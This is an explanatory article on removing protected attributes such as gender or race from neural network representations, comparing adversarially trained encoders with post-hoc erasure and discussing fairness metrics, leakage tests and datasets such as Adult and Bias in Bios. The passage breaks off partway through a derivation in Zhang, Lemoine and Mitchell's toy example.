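# Removing a protected attribute from a model's representations: adversarial training of the encoder compared with editing a fixed encoder's output

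## What it means to remove an attribute from a representation

Attribute removal methods strip one piece of information about a person, such as gender, race or age, from the numbers a neural network computes, while leaving the rest of those numbers usable. The methods come mostly from research on algorithmic fairness and are usually applied to systems that help decide something about people, such as whom to interview for a job or whom to lend money.

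In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built several programs that predict a person's profession from a short online biography, because recruiting software often has to work out from free text what someone does for a living. A modern version has an encoder, which turns the biography into a vector of typically several hundred numbers, and a classifier, which maps that vector to a profession. The vector is the representation, and predicting the profession is the main task. Gender is the protected attribute. It should not affect the prediction, but the vector may well contain information about it.

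To test whether the vectors still reveal gender, one trains a new classifier, the attacker, to predict gender from the vectors alone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, call it a leak when the attacker does better than chance. Leakage is the attacker's accuracy minus chance accuracy. If half the people are women, chance is 50%, so an attacker with 60% accuracy shows a leakage of 10 percentage points.

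### Why deleting the gender words is not enough

Deleting gender from the input usually leaves other features that predict it. For this reason, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject this approach, which they call "fairness through unawareness".

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from biographies, then trained classifiers to guess gender from the remaining text. Their sample had equal numbers of men and women within each of 21 occupations, so a classifier could not succeed by guessing "woman" for every nurse. A simple model that records which words occur still reached 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%. The network relied most on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". Deleting those words as well would not remove all the information about gender, because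 so many words correlate with it to some degree that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to remove them all. When pronouns were removed, the classifier that predicted profession gave more weight to the word "women" in every occupation.

Tables of personal data have the same problem in a cruder form. The census data in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) have one column for sex and another for family relationship, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife".

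### Two routes to a cleaner vector

If gender cannot be removed from the input, one can try to remove it from the vectors the encoder produces. In adversarial training, an adversary learns to predict gender from these vectors while the network learns to predict professions, and the training procedure adjusts the encoder's weights to make the adversary fail.

Post-hoc removal leaves the encoder unchanged. The developer runs the biographies through it and learns a separate function r that turns each resulting vector x into a new vector r(x). Gender should no longer be predictable from r(x), which should otherwise preserve as much of x as possible.

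*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes in its introduction between methods that change the model during training and methods that work on a fixed set of vectors from a pretrained language model such as BERT or GPT. It places five papers in the first group, by Edwards and Storkey, Xie and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Elazar and Goldberg, and Zhang and colleagues. The paper's own method, R-LACE, belongs to the second group. It is adversarial in that it sets a gender predictor against a remover, but the remover can only adjust a linear projection of the vectors, and the encoder's weights stay fixed. This makes R-LACE simpler, but it aims to stop only linear predictors.

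Adversarial training requires a training run and access to the encoder's weights, while post-hoc removal requires only vectors with attribute labels, so it also works on an encoder that somebody else trained. But adversarial training can reorganize what the encoder stores, whereas r can only edit the mixture of profession and gender that the finished encoder produces.

In the wider fairness literature, intervening during training is more common than adjusting a trained model. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 papers, of which 212 change the training procedure and 56 adjust a trained model. Some papers do both, and the survey covers only tabular data, so the counts are at best a rough guide to practice with text encoders.

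### Three datasets that keep coming back

UCI Adult has 48,842 rows, one per person, with 14 features each. The main task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is usually gender. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that use it. They also found the income threshold awkward, because $50,000 in 1994 was the 76th percentile of income overall but the 89th percentile among women. A program that predicts "no" for every woman is therefore right about 89% of the time, and an ordinary logistic regression is only slightly more accurate for women, at 92.7%. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold to around $25,000, enforcing equal rates of positive predictions reduced accuracy considerably more, so a method that loses little accuracy on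 Adult may lose a lot on other data.

The dialect tweets come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), whose dataset contains 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million US users sent in 2013. Elazar and Goldberg drew 166,000 of them for training. Their main task is to predict either whether a tweet mentions another user or the tweet's sentiment, which they labeled from its emojis before deleting them. The protected attribute is race, in two categories.

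Blodgett and colleagues did not ask these users their race, however. They looked up the racial make-up of the small census area each tweet came from, and fitted a statistical model that combines this with the words in the tweet. They call the neighborhood figures a "rough proxy" for an author's likely demographics, and point out that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and that some of its speakers are not African-American. An experiment on these tweets therefore removes a dialect label that depends partly on the same words the encoder reads. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that this makes it an extreme case, in which the language is highly predictive of the attribute.

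Bias in Bios is a dataset of 397,340 English biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from web pages. It covers 28 professions, the largest being professors (118,400) and the smallest rappers (1,406). The classifier's input omits the first sentence of each biography, which names the profession. Gender is binary and comes from the pronouns in the text. Later papers use slightly fewer biographies because some have since disappeared from the web.

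### Hidden attributes and fair decisions

Researchers working on attribute removal pursue two goals, often without separating them. The first is to prevent anyone from recovering gender from the representation, and leakage measures how far a method falls short of this. The second is to prevent the system's decisions from differing unfairly between men and women. There are several definitions of "unfairly", and all of them can be computed by counting right and wrong predictions in each group. *fairlib*, a software library for such comparisons (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022), computes them this way.

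Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Writing Ŷ for the prediction and A for gender, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Suppose a classifier has to pick out the surgeons among 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group are surgeons. These invented counts satisfy demographic parity:

| | Surgeons predicted "surgeon" | Others predicted "surgeon" | All predicted "surgeon" |
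|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Women | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

The totals match, but the classifier is far worse at identifying which women are surgeons. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other. They also object that it forbids a perfect classifier whenever the true outcome correlates with the attribute.

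They propose equalized odds instead, which requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true label Y: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1. In the next example half the men but only a fifth of the women are surgeons:

| | Surgeons predicted "surgeon" | Others predicted "surgeon" | All predicted "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 100 |
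| Women | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 100 |

Here equalized odds holds and demographic parity fails. A perfect classifier would always satisfy equalized odds.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real surgeons that the classifier finds, and the TPR gap is the difference in this rate between women and men. A gap of zero is what Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, a weaker condition than equalized odds because it ignores mistakes about people who are not surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the gap for a word-based classifier that had access to names and pronouns. Scaled to 1,000 surgeons and rounded to whole people, their result looks like this:

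| | Surgeons | Correctly predicted | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 854 | 606 | 71% |
| Women | 146 | 80 | 54.5% |

The gap is 16.5 percentage points to women's disadvantage. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identifies, so a recruiter who relied on it would make an existing imbalance worse. Across the 28 professions, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in the profession was 0.85, and deleting names and pronouns lowered it only to 0.74. Later papers combine the gaps for all professions into one number by taking their root mean square.

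### What zero leakage implies, and what low leakage does not

If the representation is completely independent of gender, demographic parity follows. The classifier's only input is the vector x, so the share of group a that gets a positive prediction is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σₓ P(Ŷ = 1 | x) · P(x | A = a).

Independence means that P(x | A = a) is the same for both groups, so the sum is also the same. This holds for any classifier later applied to the vectors, which is much of the appeal of removing the attribute from the representation.

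Removing the attribute from a representation does not guarantee equalized odds. Elazar and Goldberg state in an appendix that it does for balanced data like theirs, but their proof has a gap, and the first table above is a counterexample. Suppose the representation is a single bit that records whether the model predicted "surgeon". The bit is set for fifty men and fifty women, so no attacker can use it to predict gender better than chance, and the data are balanced in the way the appendix assumes. Yet the true positive rates are 90% and 60%. The proof establishes only that the true and false positive rates have the same sum in each group (90 + 10 and 60 + 40), not that each rate is the same in both groups. More generally, *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that no representation can guarantee equalized odds for arbitrary tasks.

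Complete removal can also reduce accuracy. In the second table, 50% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity gives the same share p of each group a positive prediction, so it must be wrong about at least |p − 50%| of the men and |p − 20%| of the women. These two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points for any p. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a general lower bound of this kind, which rises as removal improves. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states that, as a result, at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in base rates, which is 15% here.

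Removing an attribute completely can leave nothing useful in the representation. Suppose the encoder's only input is a yes/no feature that correlates with gender, such as whether the biography mentions a husband. An output computed from that feature can be independent of gender only if it is also independent of the feature. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) treats such cases as a reason to relax the independence requirement. It allows the mutual information between representation and attribute, which is zero exactly when the two are independent, to be as high as a chosen limit ε.

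Such partial removal gives some protection in principle, because any profession classifier can also serve as an attacker that guesses "man" whenever it predicts "surgeon". With equally large groups, this guess is right with probability ½ + ½Δ, where Δ is the demographic parity gap, the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions. The gap therefore cannot exceed twice the leakage, so a leakage of 6 points limits it to 12. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves a bound of this type, but for the best possible attacker, and nobody can be sure of having trained that one. A more powerful model may recover what weaker ones missed, as *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns, so a measured leakage of 6 points does not guarantee a gap of at most 12. Even a true bound would limit only the demographic parity gap, not the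 TPR gap.

Hiding a protected attribute better may not reduce the TPR gap. For *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) trained eight models on the dialect tweets and on Bias in Bios, seven of them with some method for reducing bias. The correlation between how well a model hid the attribute and how small its TPR gap was came to 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. The method that hid gender best in the biographies cut the attacker's accuracy from 98.0% to 76.3%, but its overall TPR gap was 15.7 points, slightly worse than the untreated model's 14.9. Another method, which deliberately gives the model gender as an input, had a gap of only 9.6 points even though the attacker's accuracy was 100%.

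These correlations come from five runs of each model, and some of the methods were not designed to hide the attribute, so the correlations are weak evidence about removal. On the tweets, the method with the lowest leakage cut the TPR gap from 38.8 points to 11.9. But methods that left far more dialect information in the vectors cut it at least as much, so leakage and the TPR gap are worth measuring separately.

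## An adversary on the hidden representation: Edwards and Storkey

Adversarial training of an encoder came to fairness research from domain adaptation, where a model trained on one kind of data, such as book reviews, has to work on another, such as reviews of kitchen equipment. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder whose output was useful for the main task but did not reveal which kind of data an example came from. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used this approach to hide a protected attribute instead.

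Edwards and Storkey wanted vectors that other people could reuse. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) had described how an impartial party could clean the data and vendors could then train whatever classifiers they liked on the result. Reusable vectors have to keep more information than any single task needs, so Edwards and Storkey's method includes a decoder.

### Four networks and one loss

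Let v be a person's data, Y the label for the main task and A the protected attribute, with Y and A coded as 0 or 1. The method trains four networks:

- The encoder turns v into the representation x.
- The decoder reconstructs v from x. Its output is Dec(x).
- The predictor estimates from x the probability that Y = 1. Its output is Pred(x).
- The adversary estimates from x the probability that A = 1. Its output is Adv(x).

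The loss has three terms, each averaged over the training data:

L = αC + βD + γE

C = mean of ‖v − Dec(x)‖²

D = mean of [A log Adv(x) + (1 − A) log(1 − Adv(x))]

E = −mean of [Y log Pred(x) + (1 − Y) log(1 − Pred(x))]

C is the reconstruction error, and E is the classifier's log-loss. D is the adversary's log-loss with the sign flipped, so a better adversary means a higher D. D is 0 if the adversary always assigns 100% probability to the correct value, and about −0.69 (the natural logarithm of ½) if it always assigns 50%. The developer chooses the weights α, β and γ.

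Write φ for the adversary's parameters and θ for those of the other three networks. The training problem is then

min over θ of max over φ of L(θ, φ).

The adversary can affect only D, and it raises D by predicting A better. The other three networks lower L by reconstructing and predicting well and by making the adversary fail.

If D were the only term, the encoder could minimize it by giving everyone the same vector. With groups of equal size, the adversary's best output would then be 50% for everyone, and no encoder can make a well-trained adversary do worse than that. But the decoder could only return an average person, and the predictor would have to give everyone the same probability, so C and E would be high. Either term alone is enough to rule out this solution. Edwards and Storkey suggest setting α to 0 when nobody will reuse the vectors, and they drop γE when there is no prediction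 task.

The reconstruction term also works against removal, because the decoder can't reproduce v without the information in v that depends on A. Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, measured this conflict on images of handwritten digits. The attribute to remove was the digit, and x was supposed to keep only the handwriting style. They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution and draws x from it. Without any censoring, a classifier predicted the digit from x with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for chance. Accuracy fell to 84.1% when the decoder received the digit as a separate input, so that x no longer had to contain it, and to 75.1% when the encoder received it as well.

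Adding an adversary brought the accuracy close to chance. This barely affected how well the model fitted the data when the decoder received the digit separately, but the model deteriorated badly when the decoder did not receive it, as in Edwards and Storkey's design.

### One round of training

Ideally one would train the adversary to its optimum after every change to the encoder, but that would take far too long. Edwards and Storkey alternate single steps instead. With λ as the step size, a round goes as follows:

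1. Draw a small random batch of people, run all four networks on it and compute L. Update only the adversary, uphill: φ ← φ + λ∇_φ L.
2. Draw another batch and compute L again. Update the encoder, decoder and predictor, downhill: θ ← θ − λ∇_θ L.

The paper's pseudocode swaps the parameter names, storing the adversary's update in θ and the others' in φ. It also uses α for both the step size and the weight of C. The updates above follow the text surrounding the pseudocode.

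The method works poorly if either the encoder or the adversary becomes much stronger than the other. The encoder learns how to change x from the slope of the adversary's output. Suppose A = 1 for women, and let u be the adversary's raw score, which a sigmoid function converts into Adv(x). For a woman, the slope of log Adv(x) with respect to u is 1 − Adv(x). If the adversary assigns a probability of 0.6 that she is a woman, the slope is 0.4. If it assigns 0.99, the slope is 0.01, so the encoder's training signal is forty times weaker when x reveals her gender most clearly. If the adversary is too weak, the slope may be large, but it points in a direction that has little to do with where x stores gender.

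Edwards and Storkey also tried skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%, and skipping the encoder's update when the adversary's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%. This sometimes helped. They do not prove that the alternation converges, and they name instability as the method's main difficulty. One cause is that the encoder can lower D against a momentarily fixed adversary by making the adversary confidently wrong, for instance by giving women the vectors that men used to have. The adversary then reverses its rule, and gender is as easy to predict as before.

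### What a defeated adversary guarantees

With unlimited capacity and training, the best adversary outputs the true probability of A given x. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, use this fact to eliminate the adversary from the problem. Without a decoder, the encoder then minimizes

γU(Y | x) − βU(A | x),

where U is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y or A that remains once x is known. If A is irrelevant to the task, the encoder can optimize both terms at once, and β hardly matters. If A and Y are correlated, as gender and income are, the terms compete and the weights determine the compromise. For the game between encoder and adversary alone, the optimum is a representation with the same distribution in both groups. *FairITR* (2026), which uses an adversary of this kind in learning rules for choosing treatments, proves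 this for its own version.

Edwards and Storkey derive a bound that also applies when removal is incomplete. It uses the H-divergence, a measure of how well the classifiers in some class H can tell two groups apart. Let h be a classifier in H that outputs 0 or 1, and let m₀(h) and m₁(h) be the shares of the two groups for which it outputs 1. The empirical H-divergence is

d = 2 · max over h in H of [m₀(h) − m₁(h)].

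The class has to be symmetric, meaning that for every h it also contains the classifier that always gives the opposite answer. Now take any classifier g in H that makes decisions from x. Its discrimination, which is the demographic parity gap, is |m₀(g) − m₁(g)|. Since g is one of the candidates in the maximum, and symmetry takes care of the sign,

|m₀(g) − m₁(g)| ≤ max over h in H of [m₀(h) − m₁(h)] = ½d.

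When the two groups are the same size, the best classifier in H predicts A with accuracy ½ + ¼d. The result is therefore the earlier rule, that the gap is at most twice the leakage, restricted to one class of classifiers.

The restriction to H matters because a classifier outside H can have a larger gap. Suppose x is 0 for half the men, 1 for the other half and ½ for every woman. If H contains only classifiers that compare x with a threshold, the largest gap any of them can produce is 50 percentage points. A classifier that outputs 1 when x is close to ½ and 0 otherwise has a gap of 100 points. Edwards and Storkey's predictor was a logistic regression and their adversary was a network with one to three hidden layers, so the adversary's class was rich enough to cover their own predictor. A vendor who trains a different kind of model on the vectors has no assurance that the adversary's class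 covers that model.

The bound also requires the maximum over H, which a trained adversary, like any attacker, may fall short of. The log-loss can make this worse when the groups differ in size. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, by Madras and colleagues, gives an example with a one-bit representation, shown here per 1,000 people:

| | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
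| Majority group | 920 | 30 |
| Minority group | 30 | 20 |

An adversary that minimizes log-loss assigns a 3.2% probability of belonging to the minority when the bit is 0 and 40% when it is 1. Because both are below 50%, it predicts "majority" for everyone and appears to have found no information about group membership. Yet a classifier that outputs the bit gives a 1 to 40% of the minority and 3.2% of the majority, a gap of 36.8 percentage points. The encoder still gets some signal because it is trained on the adversary's probabilities, not its predicted labels. Madras and colleagues replace the log-loss with the average absolute error in each group, weighting the groups equally. On Adult, this gave higher accuracy when the gap had to be small, but results were mixed when larger gaps were allowed.

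Newer work addresses both limitations. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* proves that the mutual information between x and A limits the parity gap of any decision procedure. Mutual information is generally intractable to compute, so in practice researchers have to limit it indirectly. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) trains an adversary to maximize the parity gap itself, then uses that adversary in a statistical test of the finished encoder. For a binary attribute and decision, the gap equals the absolute covariance between them divided by the variance of the attribute, which gives the adversary a simple target. The test still depends on how close the adversary comes to the optimum.

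### Income, hospital readmission and faces

Edwards and Storkey tested the method on two tabular datasets, Adult and Diabetes. Their version of Adult had 45,222 rows, with gender as the protected attribute. Diabetes contains about 100,000 US hospital records, and the task is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted. The protected attribute there is race, which they reduced to two values, Caucasian or not.

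Edwards and Storkey compared their method with the learned fair representations of Zemel and colleagues, which represent a person by degrees of membership in a set of prototypes. The prototypes are learned points in the data space, and a person belongs mostly to the nearest ones. Like Edwards and Storkey's loss, Zemel and colleagues' loss rewards reconstruction and accurate prediction, but it uses a fixed formula instead of an adversary. The formula adds up the absolute differences between the two groups' average membership in each prototype.

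Edwards and Storkey compared the methods by scoring each model as accuracy − t × discrimination, where a larger t penalizes discrimination more. In an invented example, one model has 84% accuracy and 10 points of discrimination, and another has 80% accuracy and 1 point. The first model scores higher at t = 0 (84 to 80), but the second scores higher at t = 1 (79 to 74) and t = 3 (77 to 54).

Edwards and Storkey trained 100 versions of each method with randomly drawn settings, including the number of layers and the weights β and γ. For each t from 0 to 3, they selected the version that scored best on validation data and evaluated it on test data. They repeated this on five random splits of each dataset. The adversarial method had the higher average score at every t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult and up to about t = 2 on Diabetes.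 Raising β relative to γ reduced discrimination on Adult roughly in proportion, until further increases had little effect.

The comparison used only five splits. The prototype method also often got stuck during training, so part of the advantage may come from how easily each method trains. More importantly, these experiments never measured leakage, because discrimination depends only on the predictor's decisions and Edwards and Storkey did not train a new attacker on the finished vectors.

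Zemel and colleagues had already run a simple test of this kind in 2013. They trained a linear predictor of the attribute on their representations. On all three datasets, its accuracy was much closer to 50% than that of a predictor trained on the raw data.

Edwards and Storkey's last experiment removed text from photographs. They took 10,168 face pictures, shrank them to 100 × 80 pixels in grayscale, and overlaid text at a random position on half of the training images. A is now the presence of text, and there is no predictor. The adversary's input is the reconstructed picture, because that is what one would publish. The training set never included the same face both with and without text, only pictures labeled as having it or not. A separate classifier identified which 5 × 5 patches contained text, and the autoencoder redrew only those. The paper presents the results as sample pictures,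 which look plausible at normal size but show artifacts when enlarged. Text covers a small, well-defined part of an image, and Edwards and Storkey left the harder case of removing gender from a face to future work.

### A fixed distance instead of an adversary

In the same year, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, pursued the same goal without an adversary. They penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical distance between the two groups' vectors:

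MMD = ‖mean of ψ(x) over group 0 − mean of ψ(x) over group 1‖².

The function ψ expands each vector into many features. With a suitable ψ and unlimited data, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, Louizos and colleagues used 500 random features. Since ψ needs no training, there is no adversary to keep in balance with the encoder.

Louizos and colleagues tested for the attribute with two attackers, a logistic regression and a random forest, which can find nonlinear patterns. On Adult, Zemel and colleagues' method had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination, but the random forest could still recover the attribute from its vectors. Louizos and colleagues point out that two groups can have equal average memberships but different distributions, as in the example with 0, ½ and 1 above. Their method removed more information about the attribute on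 Adult, but on a larger set of health records the random forest still predicted the attribute better than chance.

Edwards and Storkey considered it an open question when to prefer MMD to an adversary. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) called adversarial training unnecessary and sometimes counter-productive. They optimized a single information-theoretic objective and reported results at least as good as the leading adversarial methods.

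Xie and colleagues made the opposite case. They dropped the decoder, gave the attribute to the encoder as an extra input, and updated all the networks together using Ganin and colleagues' gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Their accuracy on Adult was 84.4%, against 81.3% for the variational fair autoencoder and 82.3% for the prototype method. On a small German credit dataset, the accuracies were 74.4%, 72.7% and 72.3%, in the same order. A logistic regression predicted the attribute from each of the three representations about as accurately as always guessing the larger group would, but that test would miss the nonlinear traces that the random forest had detected.

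There is also some doubt about which attribute the methods removed to produce the Adult figures. Xie and colleagues say it was age. Louizos and colleagues also say age, but their plot of the same data distinguishes men from women. Both papers reuse the data splits of Zemel and colleagues, who name gender as the attribute.

Xie and colleagues' clearest gain came on photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions, where the attribute was the lighting and the task was to identify the person. Accuracy in predicting the lighting fell from 96% to 57%, while accuracy in identifying the person rose from 78% to 89%. Because the attribute is unrelated to the task here, removing it doesn't reduce accuracy on the task and can even improve it. But 57% is still far above the 20% expected from random guessing, so much of the lighting information remained.

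### Reusing the vectors for new tasks

Edwards and Storkey presented reusing a representation for a new task as an advantage of their approach but did not test it. Zemel and colleagues had tried it once, on the Adult dataset, by learning a representation for predicting income and then using it to predict age. Compared with a predictor trained on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%.

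Madras and colleagues tested reuse more thoroughly, on the insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with being over 70 as the protected attribute. Edwards and Storkey's adversary aims at demographic parity, but Madras and colleagues can also give theirs the true label Y, so that it compares the groups among people with the same label. If this adversary is optimal, its objective limits the equalized odds gap (the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates), but only for the label used in training.

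They trained the encoder with a decoder, froze the encoder, and trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten new tasks. Each task was to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for a certain kind of condition. The adversarial encoder gave the smallest equalized odds gap on seven of the ten tasks, and on average the gap was about 20% smaller than for a classifier trained directly on the data. Accuracy fell only slightly more than with the other reused encoders.

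Madras and colleagues also trained a separate attacker, which predicted the age group with 76.1% accuracy from the adversarial encoder's vectors and 78.7% from those of an encoder trained without any fairness measure. Always guessing the larger group gives about 74%, so the adversary had removed roughly half of an already small leakage. The same test shows that MMD can be a misleading measure of leakage. In a variant whose adversary saw only the predictions, adding a decoder cut the MMD from 0.0011 to 0.000034, but the attacker's accuracy stayed at about 79%.

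### Stronger attackers

Later experiments ran the test that Edwards and Storkey had omitted, and adversarially trained encoders did poorly. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) repeated adversarial training with 100 random seeds on a synthetic problem. The results varied widely, and the encoders rarely hid the attribute completely. On real data, attackers from a different family than the training adversary, such as larger networks, could still recover it.

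In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the protected attribute from the representations that eight methods produced on six datasets. They made about 110,000 attempts, using software that automatically searches for the best classifier. With adversarially trained encoders, the classifiers often predicted the attribute well above chance. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the adversarial method's decisions looked fair, but classifiers could still predict the attribute from its vectors. Methods that add randomness to x or round it coarsely brought these predictions close to chance when the weight on fairness was high.

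Cerrato and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. If every layer maps different inputs to different outputs, x retains all the information about A that the input had, however the layers rearrange it. They state this for any network with activation functions such as the sigmoid, but that is too broad, because a layer whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same vector. The theorem also does not cover the widely used ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, although their ReLU version did not consistently remove the attribute either. Still, the theorem shows how an encoder can defeat its adversary by making the attribute hard to read without deleting it.

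*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern. In most cases, a stronger adversarial penalty made a classifier trained afterwards less accurate at predicting the attributes, but the classifier could still recover them. The paper explains this by the adversaries' limited capacity and the attributes' correlation with the prediction target.

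## An adversary on the prediction: Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell

Edwards and Storkey's adversary receives the representation, while the adversary in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) receives only the model's prediction. If the main task is to predict income, the adversary receives the estimated probability Ŷ that a person earns more than $50,000 and tries to infer the person's gender from it. It receives a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer because a yes-or-no answer provides no useful gradient for training the model.

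The adversary's other inputs and its training data determine which kind of fairness the model learns:

- For demographic parity, the adversary receives Ŷ alone.
- For equalized odds, it receives Ŷ and the true label Y.
- For equal opportunity, it receives Ŷ but trains only on people with one true label, such as high earners.

Giving the adversary the label matters because income correlates with gender in the Adult data, so even a perfect prediction helps an adversary that receives only Ŷ to predict gender. If the adversary also receives Y, Ŷ helps only when it carries information about gender that Y doesn't, which would violate equalized odds. Madras and colleagues' adversary on the hidden layer can use the label in the same way.

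### The update rule

Let W be the predictor's weights, L_P the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's loss. Both losses depend on W, since the adversary's input is the predictor's output. Write g for the gradient of L_P with respect to W, and h for the gradient of L_A with respect to W. In each training step the adversary adjusts its own weights U to lower L_A, and the predictor makes the update

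W ← W − η(g − proj_h g − αh), where proj_h g = (g·h / ‖h‖²) h.

Here η is the step size, and the projection counts as zero if h is zero. The term g improves the main task, and −αh raises the adversary's loss, with a weight α that the developer chooses. Those two terms alone would be Ganin and colleagues' gradient reversal. Zhang and colleagues add the projection, which removes the part of g that lies along h. The rest of g is perpendicular to h, so a small step along it doesn't change the adversary's loss.

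Suppose a predictor has two weights, with g = (2, 3), h = (1, 0), α = 1 and η = 0.1. Without the projection, the weights change by −0.1 × (1, 3) = (−0.1, −0.3). For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the step, so L_P falls by 1.1 and L_A falls by 0.1. This step makes gender easier to predict, because the main task's gradient for the first weight is larger than the adversarial term subtracted from it. Subtracting the projection, (2, 0), as well changes the step to −0.1 × (−1, 3) = (0.1, −0.3). L_P then falls by only 0.7, but L_A rises by 0.1.

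Without the projection, L_A changes by η(α‖h‖² − g·h), which is negative when g·h exceeds α‖h‖². With the projection, it changes by ηα‖h‖², which is never negative. These formulas hold for small steps of plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so their steps may not have followed the computed direction exactly.

The projection also changes where training can converge. Gradient reversal stops where g = αh, a compromise between accuracy and fairness that depends on α. With the projection, the update is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, so it is zero only if g and h are both zero. When information about gender improves the predictions, usually no such point exists, and the weights converge only if the step size shrinks.

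### What the three propositions guarantee

Proposition 1 describes the end of training. Let W₀ be weights for which the predictor gives everyone the same output, such as all zeros. Let U₀ be adversary weights that ignore Ŷ and are the best possible against W₀. Suppose that L_A is smooth, convex in U and concave in W, and that the two networks converge to W* and U*. Then

L_A(W*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W*, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W*, U₀).

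The first inequality holds because otherwise the adversary would still be moving toward U₀, and the second because otherwise the predictor would still be moving toward W₀. The third holds because U₀ is optimal against W₀, and the equality holds because U₀ ignores the prediction. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and the adversary does no better than if it ignored Ŷ. Zhang and colleagues concede that most neural networks violate the convexity and concavity assumptions.

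Proposition 2 connects this to demographic parity. It assumes that the attribute A is discrete and that the adversary, which receives only Ŷ, is optimal. The adversary's log-loss is then the conditional entropy H(A | Ŷ). If the adversary predicts A no better with Ŷ than without it, this loss equals the entropy H(A). This requires Ŷ and A to be independent, which is demographic parity, because any dependence would make H(A | Ŷ) smaller than H(A).

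Proposition 3 extends the argument to an adversary that also receives Y. If the adversary's loss is no lower than H(A | Y), then Ŷ is independent of A among people with the same true label, which is equalized odds. Both results extend to continuous attributes, and also to weaker adversaries, though with a weaker guarantee. For example, a linear regression adversary can rule out only a linear relationship between Ŷ and A given Y.

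All of this concerns only the prediction Ŷ, not the hidden layers. Suppose the last hidden layer stores an income score in one entry and gender in another, and the output layer uses only the score. The prediction can satisfy equalized odds perfectly while an attacker with access to the hidden layer identifies everyone's gender. On Madras and colleagues' patient records, for example, an adversary on the predictions did not lower the attacker's accuracy. An adversary on the output therefore suits a system that releases only decisions, but not one that shares its vectors with others.

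### A toy example with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method on artificial data. The protected attribute r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v follows a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1. Two separate noisy measurements of v, called u and w, each have an error variance of 1. The model receives r and u and predicts whether w is above 0.

Ordinary logistic regression learns roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ is the sigmoid function. This is close to the best possible answer because, given r and u, w has mean (u + r)/2 and variance 3/2, so it is positive with probability almost exactly σ(0.7(u + r)). The model predicts "yes" when u + r is above 0, which is true for 50% of people with r = 0 and 92% of those with r = 1. The true shares are 50% and 76%, so the model exaggerates a real difference between the groups.

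Removing r from the input would not be enough, because u is higher on average when r is 1. With an adversary that enforces demographic parity, the model keeps r and learns roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). To see why the weight on r becomes negative, write v = r + e₁ and u = v + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with variance 1. Then

u − r = e₁ + e₂,

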